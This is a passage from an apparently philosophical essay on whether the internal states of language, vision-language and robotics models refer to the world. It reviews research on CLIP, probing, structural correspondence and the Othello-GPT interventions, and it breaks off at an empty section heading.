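The philosopher Kendall Walton built an argument on this difference in *Transparent Pictures* (1984). He imagined an explorer who comes back from the jungle and claims to have seen a dinosaur. If the explorer was hallucinating, his sketches will still show a dinosaur, because they depend on what he thinks he saw, but his photographs won't. The photographs would have been different if the scene had been different, even if his beliefs had stayed the same. Walton concluded that we literally see things through photographs, much as we see them through telescopes. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, but the claim about dependence is enough for the question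 about models.

Walton thought that seeing requires more than independence from belief. He considered a machine that responds to light and prints a description of the scene. Nobody's beliefs affect the printout, yet someone who reads it doesn't see the scene. Walton's explanation is that a reader might confuse "house" with "hearse", whereas someone looking at a house is more likely to confuse it with a barn. A photograph preserves the visible similarities between things, which a description replaces with similarities between words. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede something similar in a note, where they suggest that a model might get at properties such as shape more directly through images, because language resembles what it describes only in places.

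People still choose a photograph's subject and framing, may edit the result, and usually write its label. If there are coconuts on the beach on half of all days, but the castaway only takes photographs when she sees some, each picture is accurate but the collection suggests that the beach always has coconuts. Such choices mostly affect which facts a collection contains, and each picture still depends on its subject. But editing can break that dependence, and so can image generators, whose pictures now circulate online among real photographs. A model that learns from this mixture has the same difficulty as one that learns from novels and shipping records together.

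### How captions shape what a model learns from photographs

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from about 400 million images paired with text from the internet. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a piece of text into a vector. Its training, called contrastive learning, repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of images with their captions.
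2. Turn every image and every caption into a vector.
3. Score how similar each image's vector is to each caption's vector.
4. Convert an image's scores into probabilities for the captions, and do the same for each caption over the images.
5. Adjust the weights of both networks to make the correct pairings more probable.

If s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is a number that controls how sharply the probabilities separate, then

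P(caption j | image i) = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)

and the loss for the image is −log of the probability of its own caption. Imagine a batch of three, in which a photograph of a coconut scores 3 with its own caption and 1 with each of the other two, after division by τ. Its own caption then has a probability of about 79%. If an adjustment raises the 3 to a 4, the probability rises to about 91%. CLIP's batches contained 32,768 pairs, so the model had to make much finer distinctions than this.

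The loss depends only on which caption came with which image. Suppose everybody on the islands calls a certain kind of stone a coconut. The photographs still record the difference between the stones and the fruit, but detecting that difference doesn't help the model match pictures with captions. A photograph reaches the model without passing through anyone's beliefs about its subject, but training rewards the model only for keeping what people chose to put into words. Other information may still remain in the vectors.

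Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that CLIP's states carry information about objects, since people took the photographs and wrote the captions in response to real scenes. But their account also requires that those states have the function of carrying that information, and they don't think it is obvious that contrastive training gives them that function. Training succeeds when the model matches images and captions correctly, and they see no pressure to track the world beyond what matching needs. In their 2023 preprint, they concluded that such models fail to achieve referential grounding. In the 2025 revision, they call it doubtful that CLIP achieves it.

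"Doubtful" is the more defensible verdict, because matching images to captions may require quite a lot. A photograph of a coconut and its caption have a common cause, the coconut. Unlike any causal route to a text-only model's state, the route through the photograph bypasses people's beliefs, so it meets the route through the caption at the coconut itself, or at least at the scene the castaway chose to photograph. Registering which object was in front of the camera is an efficient way to match the photograph to the caption. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about board games also relies on efficiency, and it is hard to see why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to CLIP. It would not apply to the misnamed stones, where the model follows the captions rather than the objects.

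Eichholtz (2023), in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, also denies that matching word vectors to image vectors establishes reference. Linking two sets of vectors doesn't determine what either set is about. But the objection is decisive only if the image vectors have no content about the world, and the fact that they are vectors doesn't show that.

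Unlike CLIP, many later models, such as Flamingo and LLaVA, start with a language model already trained on text and learn a mapping from an image network's vectors into the language model's. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, such a system inherits whatever referential grounding the language model had, and the mapping adds only sensorimotor grounding. They allow that further training for truthful answers could change this. Developers of the leading models of 2026 do train them on questions about images, so this exception now probably covers most of the systems people use. But a rater can check an answer only against the picture, so a rater shown a photograph of a wax coconut will approve the answer "a coconut".

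### One state for the word and the picture

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes a unit in CLIP that responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the printed word "spider". The unit is in CLIP's image network, so it responds to the word only when the word appears in a picture. Still, it is hard to maintain that a state that responds to all three is about a particular string of letters or arrangement of pixels.

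The same study shows why this falls short of world content. To classify a photograph with CLIP, a researcher gives it a list of possible labels and takes the one with the highest score. CLIP gave the label "Granny Smith" a probability of 85.6% for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple. When the researchers stuck a piece of paper labeled "iPod" on the apple, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7%.

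This is a mistake if the state's function is to register the object in front of the camera. It is less clearly a mistake if the function is to find words that tend to accompany such a picture, because online photographs that show a brand name often have captions that contain it. The labelled apple separates these two hypotheses, as the false belief about coconut milk did for text. CLIP classified the apple by the writing on it, which counts against world content in this case. This doesn't show that CLIP ignores objects in general, since it recognised the apple when it had no label.

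CLIP's training also more or less favors units that respond to both words and pictures. Templeton and colleagues reported a more surprising case in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Using only text, they searched the language model Claude 3 Sonnet for interpretable features, meaning directions in activation space. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and it also responded to photographs of the bridge. The model had seen images in training, so the overlap probably depends on someone having paired words with pictures. Still, the result makes the crude text-content hypothesis less plausible for this feature, because a photograph of a bridge contains no words for the feature to track.

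### Depth in a picture of nowhere

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to predict how to remove random noise that software has added to pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether such a model represents the layout of a scene, even though its training includes no depth measurements.

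Researchers trained linear probes on an image-generating model's activations as it produced pictures. For each region of a picture, one probe predicted how near the surface was, and another predicted whether the region belonged to the main object or the background. Both probes worked, even early in the process, when a person would still see mostly noise. The researchers then altered the activations to move the main object's outline, and the finished picture changed accordingly, so the model both had this information and used it.

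It is less clear what an error in such a state would be about, because the generator may have drawn a kitchen that never existed, with no real table whose distance could be measured. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg took their depth labels from another neural network, which estimates depth from single pictures. The state concerns the layout of the scene in the picture, which is more than a pattern of colours. Whether it also concerns real space depends on its history. Nearly all the training photographs showed real places, where near things block the view of far ones, and tracking depth presumably helped the model reconstruct those photographs. On a teleosemantic theory, that is a fair reason to say that the state has the function of registering depth. It would then exercise this function on an imaginary kitchen much as a person's depth perception does on a painting.

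In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024), El Banani and colleagues tested image models on photographs of real scenes and objects. They left each model's weights unchanged and tested its activations in two ways. First, they trained a probe to estimate depth and the direction each surface faced. Second, they checked whether the activations could be used to match the same points across two photographs of a scene or object taken from different positions.

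Several models did well at depth, including DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. CLIP did badly. This result would be expected if captions filter out information about depth, since people rarely write how far away the edge of a table is. But the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean test of that idea.

Matching points across viewpoints was harder. The models did reasonably well when the viewpoint changed slightly and much worse when it changed a lot. They therefore partly met the standard of perceptual constancy, which Schulte's account of perception relies on. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result shows what those training methods had achieved but doesn't show how much models could eventually learn from images.

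### What the hands know

Another line of research compares models with people's descriptions of their own experience. Psychologists have asked people to rate how strongly they experience the thing a word refers to through sight, touch, smell and other senses, and how much they use their hands, mouth or legs in dealing with it. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Xu and colleagues put similar questions to language models and compared the answers with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The ratings came from two sets, one by 829 people and the other by 3,500.

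The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is. They were less close on the senses and least close on movement. Models that had also learned from images, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, matched people's ratings on vision more closely than did GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned from text.

The pattern makes sense if text carries less information about some things than about others. People often write about what they like but rarely describe what their fingers do when they open a coconut. Images seem to supply some of the missing information, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides being trained on images, so the images may not explain all of the improvement. Both models are also several generations old. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) reports that vision-language models show human-like sensitivity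 to a related property, concreteness, which is how far a word stands for something one can perceive.

These ratings measure whether a model's concepts resemble human ones, which is weak evidence about reference. Someone born without a sense of smell would give unusual ratings for "coffee" and still be talking about coffee. A model could also learn from a psychology textbook to produce perfect ratings, and then its states might track only how people answer questionnaires.

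### Recording everything

In their preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider an extreme case of training a model on more senses. They imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and every movement they make. Scientists fit millions of people with one at birth, then train a network on the recordings. The network converts short clips, of perhaps five seconds, into vectors and learns to predict the next clip from those before it. Given the start of somebody's afternoon, it could produce hours of sights, sounds and movements that nobody could distinguish from a real recording.

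Such a model would have ample sensorimotor grounding. Its vector for "coconut" would be connected to the roughness of the shell and the weight of the fruit in a hand. But it would learn as a language model does, by predicting the next item in a record of other people's interactions with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensorimotor grounding does not guarantee referential grounding. They agree that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, and would often mirror the structure of what people sensed. They treat this as a difference of degree and place language models, vision-language models and the imaginary model on one continuum.

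The thought experiment refutes the view that having senses automatically brings reference. It is less persuasive as an example of a system whose states might lack content about the world. Tracking a coconut while it is out of sight would help the model predict what a person will feel when she reaches behind the rock where she left it. If prediction can give a state the function of tracking an Othello board, it could surely give one the function of tracking a coconut. The sensory recordings also don't pass through anyone's beliefs about coconuts.

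Unlike a child, though, the imaginary model gets no evidence about the effects of its own actions. Suppose the people with implants only climb palms that look sound, and 2% of those palms break. If they climbed palms at random, 30% would break. The recordings contain hardly any attempts to climb a rotten palm, so they provide little evidence about what would happen. A system that could try it, even on a small scale, would get evidence that other people's choices had not filtered.

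### Robots that follow instructions and robots that learn

Attaching a language model to a robot does not by itself provide such a source. SayCan, a system Google researchers presented in 2022, shows why. A user gives the robot an instruction such as "bring me an apple". The language model estimates how useful each step in a fixed list would be for that instruction, and a separate component estimates, from what the robot's camera shows, how likely the robot is to succeed at the step. SayCan multiplies the two estimates and picks the step with the highest product.

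To take an example with invented numbers, suppose someone asks for a coconut while the robot is in a kitchen that has none. The language model gives "pick up the coconut" 0.6 and "go to the beach" 0.3. The other component gives the pick-up a 5% chance of success and the trip 90%. Multiplying these gives 0.03 for the pick-up and 0.27 for the trip, so the robot goes to the beach. The language model would have given the same 0.6 if a coconut had been lying at the robot's feet, so only the other component makes the robot's choice depend on where coconuts actually are.

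Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that the language model in SayCan is frozen, so its weights stay the same whether the robot succeeds or fails. The robot's movements therefore can't have selected any of the model's states. The two authors consider whether the examples in the prompt could give the model a new task, but those examples teach it to produce goals. The robot is supposed to change the world to match a goal, so a goal isn't false when the world doesn't match it. They leave open whether producing goals gives the model some other standard of success, but point out that the robot's body would contribute nothing to such a standard.

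General-purpose models now do well in arrangements of this kind. In tests by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves. When they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot, they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks. The tests covered walking robots and robotic arms as well as classic exercises such as balancing a pendulum. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a success like this can reveal world content that the language model already had, but the robot did not put it there. (One could also say that the content belongs to the whole system, in which case the language model's own history matters less. They raise this possibility for AI agents generally and don't resolve it.)

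The case is different for vision-language-action models, which use a single trained system to turn camera images and instructions into movements. RT-2 and OpenVLA began as models of text and images, and their developers then trained them further to control robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière give Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series as more recent examples, which learn from images, language, movements and readings of the robot's own joints. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that at least some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot bring about certain results. If a state represents a cup as three centimetres to the left of where it is, the gripper misses it, regardless of what anyone has written or believes about the cup.

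This argument needs more care, because much of this training is imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, and the model learns to reproduce the recorded movements. If the person misses the cup and the recording stays in the training set, the model lowers its loss by missing the cup in the same way. This is a smaller-scale version of the sensorigraph case. Developers normally prefer recordings of successful attempts, so success helps explain what the model learns, as it does when shepherds choose which dogs to breed, but the model is still learning from someone else's movements.

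Training on the robot's own attempts removes that limitation. In 2025 Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a version that practises tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry, with training that favours the movements that led to better results. The company reported that this more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of the hardest tasks. A person may still have to mark an attempt as a success or a failure, but she is judging something that has just happened in front of her. This is the strongest case so far for states with world content, at least where the content concerns the positions and shapes of things that the robot handles. The same model's states about the capital of Poland still depend on text.

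Language can also help with movement. Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, trained a model to describe a robot's movements in words. Given two frames from a video, for instance, it had to produce a description such as "Move right 5cm". On kinds of robot it had not encountered in training, the model succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 0% for a leading earlier model. Such a description is a kind of caption, but if the distance comes from the robot's own position readings, the caption does not depend on anyone's belief about how far the robot moved.

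## If a model's states mirror the world's structure, are they about the world?

A street map of Paris can't sense the city or act on it, but it helps people find their way because marks that are close together on the paper stand for places that are close together in the city. Many philosophers think that some mental representations work in a similar way. Researchers have found that the states of text-trained models partly mirror how colours, places and dates are related. If mirroring were enough for a state to be about the world, it would matter much less that a model had encountered only text.

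### Four cities and a relation-preserving map

A structural correspondence is a mapping under which relations among internal states mirror relations among external things. Take some states with a relation R between them, and some things with a relation S. A function f that assigns a thing to each state preserves the relation if, for all states x and y,

R(x, y) holds exactly when S(f(x), f(y)) holds

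R and S can be very different relations. On a weather map, for example, being redder can stand for being hotter. If we want to compare distances, the condition is about pairs of states:

d(x, y) < d(u, v) exactly when D(f(x), f(y)) < D(f(u), f(v))

Here d is the distance between two activations and D is the distance between two places. The table compares the distances between four American cities with invented distances between a model's states for them.

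| Pair of cities | Kilometres | Distance between states |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle and Los Angeles | 1,540 | 1.9 |
| Boston and Miami | 2,020 | 2.7 |
| Los Angeles and Miami | 3,770 | 4.7 |
| Seattle and Boston | 4,010 | 5.0 |
| Los Angeles and Boston | 4,180 | 5.2 |
| Seattle and Miami | 4,400 | 5.5 |

The six distances allow 15 comparisons of one pair of cities with another, and the states match the real order in all 15. Researchers often summarise this kind of agreement with Kendall's τ, the number of comparisons that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total. Here τ is 1.

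Now suppose we swap north and south, so that Seattle's state stands for Los Angeles, Boston's stands for Miami, and vice versa. Thirteen of the 15 comparisons still agree, and τ is 0.73. So a mirror-image map of the United States fits the model's four states almost as well as the correct map. Such near misses would usually be rarer with more cities, but even a fairly good correspondence can fail to settle which thing each state corresponds to.

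### Colours, places and directions

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) took vectors for 18 common colour words from BERT and two similar text-trained models. They compared these vectors with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people.

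When the researchers put each word into the same set of simple sentences, the best layer of BERT had a τ of 0.24, meaning that about 62% of comparisons agreed, compared with 50% expected by chance. This modest correspondence disappeared when they shuffled the colours.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world in the Llama-2 language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For the largest model, the probe scored 0.91 on places left out of its training. Probes on the same model scored 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City.

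Gurnee and Tegmark point out a possible problem with this result. A model might have one feature for being in France, another for being in Japan, and so on, without representing where those countries are. The probe could then learn each country's position from the coordinates in its own training data, so the map would be in the probe, not the model.

To check this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places' predictions that landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Leaving out the country raised this share from 7% to 16%, still far below the 50% expected by chance. The probe tended to place the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They call this weak evidence that the model itself has some of the geometry.

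*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether a model could apply the relations it had learned between words to a new setting. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, labelled with directions such as "north" and "east", and then tested it on directions left out of the examples. The correct answer was among its three most probable answers 60% of the time. They also rotated all the labels together, so that "north" might label the right-hand side of the grid. The model did just as well, at 61%, but its score fell to 9% when they assigned the labels at random. Much smaller models did poorly.

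GPT-3 could not have done this by remembering where "north" usually goes on a grid. It seems to have relied on the relations between the directions. But its success in the rotated worlds also shows a limit of structure, because those relations fit a rotated world as well as the real one and so do not determine which way north is. That information had to come from the examples in the prompt, which were also text.

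### When text models and image models agree

A text model and an image model learn from different data, so any similarity between them needs an explanation. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, compared fourteen models of each kind. For each concept, they averaged an image model's vectors for many photographs and a text model's vectors for the name in many Wikipedia sentences. They then looked for the rotation or reflection Ω that brought the image vectors A closest to the text vectors B:

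minimise ‖ΩA − B‖, with ΩᵀΩ = I

The condition ΩᵀΩ = I means that Ω can turn or flip the whole set of vectors but can't stretch or bend it. The method therefore works only if the two sets already have a similar shape. Li and colleagues fitted Ω on 70% of the concepts and tested it on the rest, with 79,059 possible names. For the best pairs of models, a correct name was among the nearest 100 about 64% of the time. When they shuffled the words, this fell to about 0.1%.

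They conclude that both kinds of model must be modelling the world, because the world is the only thing their training data have in common. That inference is hasty for many of the image models they used. Two of the three families had learned to sort photographs into categories that people had named, so human concepts were a second common source. The third family, which matched the text models least well, learned without labels by filling in hidden parts of photographs, but people had still chosen what to photograph.

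Photographs of a royal palm landed near "palm tree" and "coconut palm", but also near "palazzo", "paladins" and "palmtop", which share little with palms except spelling. These errors suggest that the text model's vectors reflect both what the words are about and how people spell them.

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola suggest in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as models improve, they converge on one shared representation of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. On this view, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it, images and text are both projections of the same underlying world. Huh and colleagues found that better language models tended to match image models more closely, but the match was still limited. On their main measure, the share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common, the best score between a language model and an image model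 was about 0.16 out of 1.

Later studies also found some convergence. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the structure shared by text and image models reflects subtle distinctions that people make. According to *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026), researchers can raise or lower the degree of convergence by choosing which images to test.

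*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the directions in each model that most increase its tendency to name a particular thing. These directions mostly matched across models after a rotation. A direction from a text-only model could change which object a vision-language model reported in part of a picture.

### From a shared pattern to reference

Anders Søgaard's *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023) uses findings like these to argue that a model's states can be about the world. People everywhere live in much the same world, so concepts occur together in fairly stable patterns across languages, and between language and images. A text-trained model picks up these patterns. If its vectors are arranged irregularly enough, there is only one good way to match them to things in the world, just as there is only one good way to lay an outline of Italy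 over a satellite photograph. Søgaard concludes that models can probably learn from text alone what words refer to.

The argument undermines the claim that text contains no clues to reference. Someone with the octopus's vectors and a large collection of unlabelled photographs might work out which vectors go with coconuts. But the octopus has no photographs to match its vectors to. Li and colleagues likewise supplied both sets of vectors and fitted the rotation themselves. Even if an outsider could match a state to coconuts, the state might not have been about coconuts before the match was made.

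In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill use the same kind of structure to explain meaning rather than reference. They hold that much of a concept's meaning is its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts. A model's states could then be meaningful without being connected to referents, since many meaningful words have no clear referent.

Their view makes it easier for a model to have meaning, but harder to explain how its states are about the world. On Putnam's Twin Earth, "water" has the same relations to "rain", "drink" and "river" as it does on Earth, but it refers to a different liquid, so something besides those relations must determine which liquid a state is about.

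### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in reply to Bertrand Russell's view that we know the external world only through its structure. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough things in it has any structure we like.

For example, we can pair the four city states with a kettle, a spoon, a plate and a lemon, and define the "gap" between two of these objects as the distance between their paired states. The kettle and the spoon then have a gap of 1.9. This pairing meets the formal definition of a structural correspondence, but nobody would say that the model represents the kitchen.

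The obvious reply is that we made up the gaps to fit, whereas distance in kilometres is a real relation that exists whatever the model does. The experiments guard against made-up relations. Abdou and colleagues chose their colour space before looking at the models, and Li and colleagues tested their mapping on concepts they had not used to fit it. A relation invented to fit some of the data would be very unlikely to hold for concepts left out of the fitting.

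But even if we count only real relations, the same structure can match several of them. Distances between cities also correspond roughly to flight times and, across a continent, to differences in sunrise time. They may also correspond to how often people write about the cities together, which is the main difficulty for models trained on text.

### A map made from newspapers

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) recovered a rough map of the United States from newspapers, long before current language models. They compared the names of 50 large cities using latent semantic analysis, which treats two words as similar if they occur in similar paragraphs. They then arranged the cities in two dimensions so that names that were similar by this measure were close together. The resulting layouts correlated with the real map at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*,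 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Most of the articles were not about geography, but cities in the same region tend to come up in similar contexts.

Text can also produce a map of a place that does not exist. According to *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012), *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle Earth. A map-like pattern is therefore not enough to show that the place it maps exists. But the fictional case doesn't show that a similar pattern for American cities is unrelated to America, just as maps of fictional places give us no reason to doubt a road atlas.

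*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains how such patterns could arise. Suppose that how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and that neighbouring months appear together most. We can put these frequencies in a 12-by-12 table. If we number the months k = 0 to 11, a standard result about such tables is that their main patterns of variation are waves:

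cos(2πk / 12) and sin(2πk / 12)

If we plot one wave against the other, the months form a circle. A model that compresses the table therefore tends to arrange the months in a circle, even though it received only word counts. Similarly, historical dates form a curved line and places form a curved sheet. The study proves this for simple word vectors and finds that its predictions carry over to larger models.

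In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result this could explain. He repeated their analysis with static word vectors, which record the words that tend to occur near a given word and stay the same in every sentence. The average of the vectors for the words in a place's name predicted its coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with about 0.87 for the smallest Llama-2 model. Spelling was one of the clues, as the vectors for places farther east were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred".

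Averaged word vectors can't distinguish places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These reached 0.79 on coordinates. They reached 0.80 on the year a historical figure died, which is not reliably different from Llama-2's 0.82.

Half of Llama-2's predictions were within about 760 km of the true location, compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors. But a high R² doesn't require locating places within their countries, since giving each place the average position of its country yields an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2's ordering of places was only weakly related to the real one. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average.

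The colour results could have a similar explanation. Abdou and colleagues also tested fastText, a set of static word vectors, and got a τ of 0.23, almost the same as BERT's 0.24.

Barenholtz's results show that an accurate probe is poor evidence that a state mirrors the world rather than the text. He does not conclude that language models lack models of the world, and the largest model he tested was small by current standards.

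Both hypotheses are still possible. Words co-occur as they do in newspapers because Boston is closer to New York than to Seattle, so the co-occurrence explanation describes how information about geography reaches the model. Similarly, a cartographer who has never left home could draw a coast from sailors' letters. All the structure in her map would come from text, but it would still be a map of the coast, because she drew it to help ships avoid rocks.

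To separate the two hypotheses, we need cases where the structure of the world differs from the structure of the text. Newspapers probably mention London together with New York more often than with Tirana, though Tirana is much closer to London. If a model's states put London closer to Tirana than to New York, they would match the map better than they match how often the cities are mentioned together. However, someone who thinks the states are about text could still appeal to a subtler pattern in it, such as which countries' names appear near each city's name.

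### Orbits without gravity

Some defenders of world content argue that a model could not predict so well without capturing the structure that produced its data. Vafa and colleagues tested this idea with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a neural network of the same general kind as a language model to predict the next positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Each simulation followed Newton's law of gravitation, on which the force between two bodies is

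F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The model predicted orbits very accurately. The researchers then gave it a small amount of further training to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model had learned to predict orbits using something like Newton's law, but its force predictions were poor. When the researchers used software to find a formula that fitted those predictions, the result looked nothing like Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

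One can predict orbits without a theory of gravity, as Kepler did decades before Newton explained them. The model seems to have found shortcuts that worked for orbits and little else. So we can't infer from good predictions alone that a model has learned the structure that generated its data.

The model in the study may still have represented something about planets. A system could track where a planet is without representing the force on it, as people did for thousands of years. Another model with more varied training might also need something like the law. But anyone who claims that a model mirrors a particular structure needs more evidence than its success at the task it was trained on.

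### Correspondences that do some work

Most philosophers who accept structural accounts of representation add that the system must *exploit* the correspondence. A common example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains cells that each become active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be strongly connected to each other. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the rat can use these connections to find a short path to food before it sets off. If the connections matched the layout of its surroundings less well, the rat would choose worse routes, so the match helps explain its success.

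Drawing on Nicholas Shea's work, Williams divides the requirement into two conditions. First, later processing must be causally sensitive to the relations among the states. Shea imagines that someone's neurons differ slightly in colour and that these differences happen to mirror something in her environment. The colours would not represent anything, because no process in her brain responds to them. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the relations match the thing supposedly represented. Williams imagines a frog whose neural activity happens to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses those patterns, its success in catching flies does not depend on their match with the asteroids.

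These conditions answer the kitchen example in Newman's objection, since none of the model's successes depend on a kettle or a lemon. They also clarify what it would take to choose between geography and text. Suppose a user asks whether Boston or Seattle is closer to Miami. A model could compare the distances between its states for the three cities. Or it could have learned that people often call Boston and Miami East Coast cities, and answer without using those distances. A probe cannot show which it does, because it can recover the same coordinates either way. Researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the answers. If the model does use the distances, we still need to know whether they help because they match the map or because they match what people write, which depends partly on what counted as success in training.

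## Can experiments show which correspondence a model uses?

Someone who studies a castaway's letter may be able to tell from the slope of the handwriting that she is left-handed, but an islander who follows the letter's directions to the coconuts doesn't use the slope. Similarly, a probe can find information in a model's activations that later parts of the network don't use.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

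*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of a model's input, and a way to test each one.

*Information* requires the activations to carry information about the property. To test this, a researcher trains a probe and checks that it works on examples it has not seen. The probe's score then sets a minimum for the mutual information between the property Z and the activations h:

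I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and L is the probe's average loss. If a noun is equally likely to be singular or plural, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the noun's number. If carrying information about something were enough to represent it, a good probe would be enough to show that a model represents a property. Goldstein and Levinstein note that language models would then face no special barrier to representing the world.

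*Use* requires the model to draw on that information to perform its task. To test this, the researcher changes the activations so that probes for the property give less certain predictions, while probes for other properties give roughly the same ones. If the model was using the information, its output should get worse in a predictable way. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If the change makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If the model instead produces "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its prediction may be worse, but it still treats the subject as singular, so the change must have damaged something else.

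The model may also extract the information in a different way than any single probe does. Harding therefore requires the change to work against every plausible probe. Researchers can only approximate this by training several probes.

*Misrepresentation* requires that the activations could represent the property incorrectly. Harding imagines that the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, without changing anything else. If BERT then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the diagnosis was probably right.

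*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out this last criterion, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for that paper's purposes. The criterion may be unnecessary for deciding whether a model has representations at all. But different states count as mistaken under the world-content and text-content hypotheses, so deciding between them requires a test for mistakes.

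Harding's test can't settle the dispute by itself, because she stipulates the model's task. In the example of Poland's capital, whether "Warsaw" is a mistake would depend on the task we stipulated. Harding stipulates the task to keep her tests separate from the grounding problem. *Representation in large language models* accepts this as reasonable for her purposes but argues that a general account should avoid making representation relative to a task.

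### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move flips any line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. A move can flip discs several squares away, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes some work.

Othello-GPT is a small language model trained only on such lists. It has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The version that later researchers reused was trained on games of randomly chosen legal moves, so it had no strategy to imitate and only had to predict which moves were legal.

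*Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested whether the model uses an internal board. The experiment works as follows:

1. Give the model a list of moves, and train probes to read from its activations whether each square is empty, black or white.
2. Choose a disc, and change the activations until the probe reads the other colour on that square.
3. Let the rest of the network finish its calculation.
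4. Compare the moves it now predicts with the legal moves on the altered board.

The model's predictions mostly followed the altered board, even when the researchers created positions that no legal game can reach. This is strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the board, because it could not have learned what usually follows such positions.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then found that a simpler probe could read the board if its labels were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". The earlier probes were therefore trained to detect a slightly different property from the one the model encodes most directly. So an intervention can succeed even when researchers are slightly wrong about what the state represents.

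Other models seem to develop a similar encoding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game. They report recovering the board layout without supervision with up to 99% accuracy, and finding very similar board features across the models. This makes it unlikely that the original result was specific to one network. But similar features don't show that all seven models use them as Othello-GPT does. Testing that would require intervening on each model.

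The encoding may also be less complete than these scores suggest. Vafa and colleagues, who found that a model could predict orbits without anything like Newton's law, tested Othello too. When they trained a model further to reconstruct the board, it sometimes got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. The model may therefore encode only the features of the board that determine the legal moves.

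Even a perfect internal board would not show whether the model's state has world content, because the record of moves in computer-generated games always matches the board. Facts about countries and cities are a better test, because what people write about them can be wrong.

### One vector for many capitals

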